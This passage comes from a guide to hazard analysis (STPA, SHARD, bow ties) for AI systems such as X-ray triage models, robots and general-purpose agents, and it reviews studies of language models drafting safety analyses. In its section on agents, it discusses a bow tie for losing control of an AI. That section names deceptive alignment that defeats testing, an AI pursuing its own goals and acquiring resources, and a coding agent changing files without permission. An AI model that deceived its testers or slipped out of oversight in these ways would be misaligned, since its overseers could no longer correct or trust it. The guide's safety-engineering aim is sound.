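| Robot working with people | STPA | SHARD for sensor data and commands, then a bow tie for physical harm | The robot and the person each act on what they think the other is doing |
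| General-purpose model or agent | STPA, for each important use | Lists of known risks, tests of the model, and bow ties for a few specific events | There is no single workflow, and many people and programs share control |

The X-ray queue and the sepsis model are both narrow models in a fixed workflow. SHARD quickly finds the wrong, missing and late outputs in such systems, and the STPA that supplements it can be small. For the X-ray queue, an STPA limited to the radiologists' work would have shown that they might stop reading the bottom of the list.

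For robots, the choice is closer. The analyses of the dressing robot and MammoBot both started with SHARD and added STPA to cover the people involved. Starting with STPA seems better, because MammoBot's hazards came more from people's mistakes than from broken parts. Once a team knows who is supposed to do what, it knows which signals matter most and can apply SHARD to those. A bow tie is useful for an event such as "the arm presses too hard on the patient", since force limits and stop buttons work during operation.

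A robot also needs a new analysis for each setting it works in. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients cannot easily move away, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not understand a warning. If a manufacturer's hazard log gave one severity rating for all three settings, it would be wrong for at least two of them.

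### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model may write code for one customer and answer medical questions for another. An agent built on it can also choose its own steps, so analysts cannot draw every flow in advance. They can still draw who gives the agent its task, what it may do without asking, who can stop it and how that person would know when to do so, which makes STPA the better place to start. If the product has a fixed workflow, such as a model that sorts incoming letters, the team can treat it as a narrow system and use SHARD.

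In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett rated ten techniques from other industries. They "recommended" bow ties, partly for their simplicity, but only "encouraged" STPA. They also told companies to use several techniques together, and warned that all ten would be insufficient without tests for dangerous capabilities. The preference for bow ties made sense for companies with little experience of safety engineering, but it is less convincing for agents, whose dangers depend heavily on how people and programs share control.

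A year later, Gipiškis and colleagues published a catalogue of risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They designed the list of risk sources as a checklist, so that a team is less likely to overlook one. They say it is not exhaustive, and they deliberately give no guidance on when to use each countermeasure. The best time to consult the catalogue is after the team has done its own STPA, because a team that starts from a list may stop looking for risks when it reaches the end.

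*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent advice. It recommends that developers describe each path from a source of danger to a harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Developers' published estimates mostly measure a model's capabilities, which are only one input to estimating risk. For example, evidence that a model can explain how to attack a power station does not show how many people would try, or whether the station's defences would hold.

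Touzet and colleagues include a short bow tie for losing control of an AI, as an illustration of the method:

| Part of the bow tie | Entries |
|---|---|
| Causes | Unexpected new capabilities; rapid self-improvement; deceptive alignment (the model only appears to share its developers' aims) |
| Preventive barriers | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave); limits on computing power; tools for interpreting the model's workings |
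| Top event | "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" |
| Consequences | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; global catastrophe |
| Mitigation barriers | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; planned incident response |

The example is a useful start, but several entries would break the rules of the CCPS and EI handbook. Red teaming before release cannot stop anything afterwards, so it belongs lower on the diagram, with the tests that keep barriers working. An interpretability tool is a barrier only if it runs during operation and a person or system acts on its warnings. Human oversight is on the wrong side of the diagram, since the top event is that humans have already lost control. Deceptive alignment is also a common cause, because a model that behaves well whenever it is tested would defeat the red teaming as well.

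A narrower top event, such as "a coding agent changes a file it has no permission to change", would be easier to work with. The company could then list barriers that act at the time, including a permission system that blocks the change and a monitor that pauses the agent, and test how often each one fails. The company would need many such bow-tie diagrams. Even together they would not cover every way to lose control, which is another reason to do the STPA first.

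The STPA example from Touzet and colleagues is more precise. In it, an automated policy checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol while the human override is delayed, so a malicious user gets instructions for making a pathogen. An analyst should split this into two unsafe control actions, one for the checker and one for the person, because the two need different remedies.

Developers' current safety frameworks do not seem to rely on any of these methods to find hazards. Touzet and colleagues report that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks mention safety cases, which are a way to argue about risks but a poor way to discover them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the use of established risk and hazard analysis for the most advanced AI "remains comparatively limited". They add that most organisations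 do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Companies may do more internally than they publish.

A safety case needs systematic hazard identification, as Mylius argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also says that safety assurance depends on hazard identification, but notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced models should look for. STPA gives these developers at least a way to begin, because it starts from losses.

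### Joining the results

When a team uses several methods, it should carry each finding into the next document. A deviation or loss scenario becomes part of the bow tie, a requirement becomes a control, and a control becomes a claim that needs evidence. The table shows this for three findings about the X-ray queue.

| Finding | Place in the bow tie | Requirement | Place of the control | Claim | Evidence |
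|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARD 6: an urgent image gets a plausible but low score | Threat | A second model must re-read low-scoring images and move up any it rates urgent | Barrier | It misses no more than 10% of the first model's mistakes | Test on past images that the first model scored too low |
| SHARD 1: no score arrives | Threat | Software must move unscored images to the top | Barrier | It does so within a minute of a missing score | Test with the model switched off |
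| STPA 4: radiographers trust the scores and look too quickly | Degradation factor on the hourly sweep | The screen must hide the scores during the sweep | Degradation control | Radiographers miss no more than 10% of urgent images | Old urgent images mixed into the sweep |

A finding that could cause the top event by itself goes into the bow tie as a threat, and one that only weakens a barrier goes in as a degradation factor. Some findings are neither. The loop in which a better second model makes the radiographers careless does not fit in a bow tie, so the team should keep it in the STPA and address it in the written argument.

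The team also needs to sort the requirements by their place in the bow-tie diagram. A requirement that meets the criteria for a barrier goes on the main line, while a rule about testing or training is usually a degradation control. If a design change removes a threat, no barrier is needed, but the team should record the change so that nobody later reverses it.

The team should then check the links in both directions, confirming that every serious finding leads to a control or a written reason for leaving it out, that every barrier addresses a known finding, and that every claim has evidence. A barrier without a finding may be a waste of money, or it may address a danger that the team knows about but has not written down. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a software tool that can help with this record-keeping.

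The team should review the joined analysis once more with an attacker in mind, as a study of a dam shows. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the controls of a spillway gate, which releases excess water. They found 18 deviations with HAZOP and used the bow tie to show the layers of protection. Both methods assume accidental causes, but an attacker could cause several deviations at once, and could defeat barriers that looked independent if they shared a network.

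In April 2025, hackers opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through a web page with a weak password, and water ran for four hours before the operators regained control. For the X-ray queue, the equivalent question is whether someone with one stolen password could change the scores, switch off the second model and silence the alert that would report the shutdown.

### What to redo when the model changes

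When the model is updated, the losses and the top event usually stay the same, and so does the drawing if the new model takes the same inputs and gives the same kind of output. But the update invalidates most of the evidence about the model and some of the evidence about unchanged barriers.

In the earlier example, the first X-ray model gave low scores to 100 urgent images a year, and two barriers that each missed 10% left 1 patient a year waiting too long. Suppose the supplier improves the first model so that it makes only 50 such mistakes a year. The remaining 50 are the hardest images, and the second model, though unchanged, misses 80% of them. The sweep then receives 40 images and still misses 10%, so 4 patients a year wait too long instead of 1.

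After each update, the team should therefore do the following before the new version goes live:

- Measure the new model's errors, then measure every other AI barrier again on those errors.
- Go back over each SHARD row whose cause or effect involves the model, including changes in the scale of its scores and in its speed.
- Ask what the users learned from the old version. Radiologists who know that it struggled with dark images may watch for those and miss a new weakness.
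- Check whether the safeguards still match what the model can do, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires.
- Find every claim in the safety argument that rests on tests of the old version, and mark it as unsupported until new results arrive.

An analyst can also study the update itself. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to products with machine-learned parts, treats a data scientist's change to a model as a control action. The hospital could ask what happens if nobody updates a model that has become inaccurate, if someone installs an update before the tests are finished, or if only half of the scanners switch to the new version. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the hospital also needs a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice. Otherwise the hospital may not know that its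 analysis is out of date.

### Using language models to draft the analysis

SHARD and STPA produce long tables, which language models can fill in minutes. Siddique mentions tool vendors who promise to cut certification work by 60 to 80%. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support using these models to assist a team, but not to replace it.

In the early work, the results depended heavily on how people used the model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of a car's emergency brakes and of electricity demand management. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human help but could outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini do STPA and FRAM by themselves. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up its own earlier answers, which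 is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before.

A language model's draft can closely resemble an expert's hazard analysis and still be mostly wrong. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant drawing. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios made sense, depending on the model. Most of the safeguards were procedures, the weakest kind of control. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may well do better.

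In *SAFARI*, the largest recent test, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 real cases from industrial car projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. They asked nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, to describe each hazard and rate it. The car industry's safety standard bases the rating on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid it. The lowest rating, QM, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

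| What the models had to do | Best result |
|---|---|
| Name the people at risk | 1.00 out of 1 |
| Describe how the event unfolds in its setting | 0.20 out of 1 |
| Give the right overall rating (average F1 score across the ratings) | 0.26 out of 1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better at exploring hazards than at rating them. The descriptions also seem to need close checking, given the score of 0.20. One description left out the 33-metre gap to the vehicle ahead, which affects whether the driver has time to react. The expert's version mentioned a hill that is missing from the scenario as printed, so the low score may be partly unfair to the models.

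Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering made a dangerous error more common. They wrongly rated 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety measures as QM, up from 14.9%. A detailed explanation is therefore no reason to trust a low rating. A simple set of rules with no AI also performed better overall than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. The study covers only one kind of malfunction, so the figures may differ for other hazards.

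Giving a language model less freedom can reduce invalid output. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) used small models to write accident scenarios based on reports to NASA. In the chosen set-up, 13% of the results broke the required format or did not match the request. When a separate program chose the combination of causes and the model only wrote the story, none did. However, these checks did not test whether the scenarios made sense, and the study judged realism by similarity to past reports, which penalises new hazards.

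In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use the same idea for STPA. Their software creates an empty slot for each of the four ways each control action could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it cannot skip any. This ensures a complete table but not a complete analysis, because the model also draws the control structure. If it leaves out the night-shift radiologist, the table will have no slots for that person's actions.

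Siddique argues that having an AI model write the first draft for experts to correct narrows what the experts think of. They accept the draft's way of dividing up the problem, spend most of their time checking what is there, and doubt their own ideas that are missing from the draft. In Siddique's theory, these three effects multiply. If each left experts with 80% of their ability to find what the draft had missed, together they would leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The theory draws on research into how people use automation, but nobody has measured these percentages in safety teams.

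Siddique describes three alternatives: people and the model work separately and someone combines the results, people finish their own analysis and then ask the model for gaps, or the model only handles formatting and cross-references. The second is best for most teams because it lets the experts form their own view first and still uses the model's breadth. The experts should do the severity ratings themselves and expect to reject much of what the model suggests. In one study Siddique cites, about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed correction.

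### Signs of a badly done analysis

A reviewer with only an hour should pick the most serious harm and trace it from the first table to the final evidence. If it can't be traced all the way, the rest of the document probably has the same problem. Each of the signs below is a reason to ask a question, though none proves that a system is dangerous.

| Sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| The drawing shows the software and nobody who uses it | Who acts on the output, and what do they do when it is wrong? |
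| Nobody who does the daily work took part | Which steps do staff skip on a busy day? |
| Causes stop at "human error", "sensor failure" or "model error" | Why did it seem right at the time, and why did nothing correct it? |
| A requirement just reverses the danger, as in "staff must not stop too soon" | How would anyone know that they were breaking it? |
| Training, testing or "human oversight" appears as a barrier | What detects the problem, who decides and what happens next? |
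| A threat is only a missing control, such as "settings not optimised" | What physical or clinical event would follow? |
| Two AI models appear as separate barriers | How often does one miss what the other got wrong? |
| Every barrier is green | Who last checked each one, and when? |
| Requirements say "appropriate" or "sufficient" | What is the limit, and did the team set it before the test? |
| The document records no objections and no unfinished claims | What did people disagree about? |
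| The test results are older than the model | Which claims has the team tested on this version? |
| The text would fit any hospital, or cites a standard that does not exist or apply | Did a language model write it, and who checked it? |
| Nobody can say which model, version and prompt produced a draft | How could the team repeat or correct it? |
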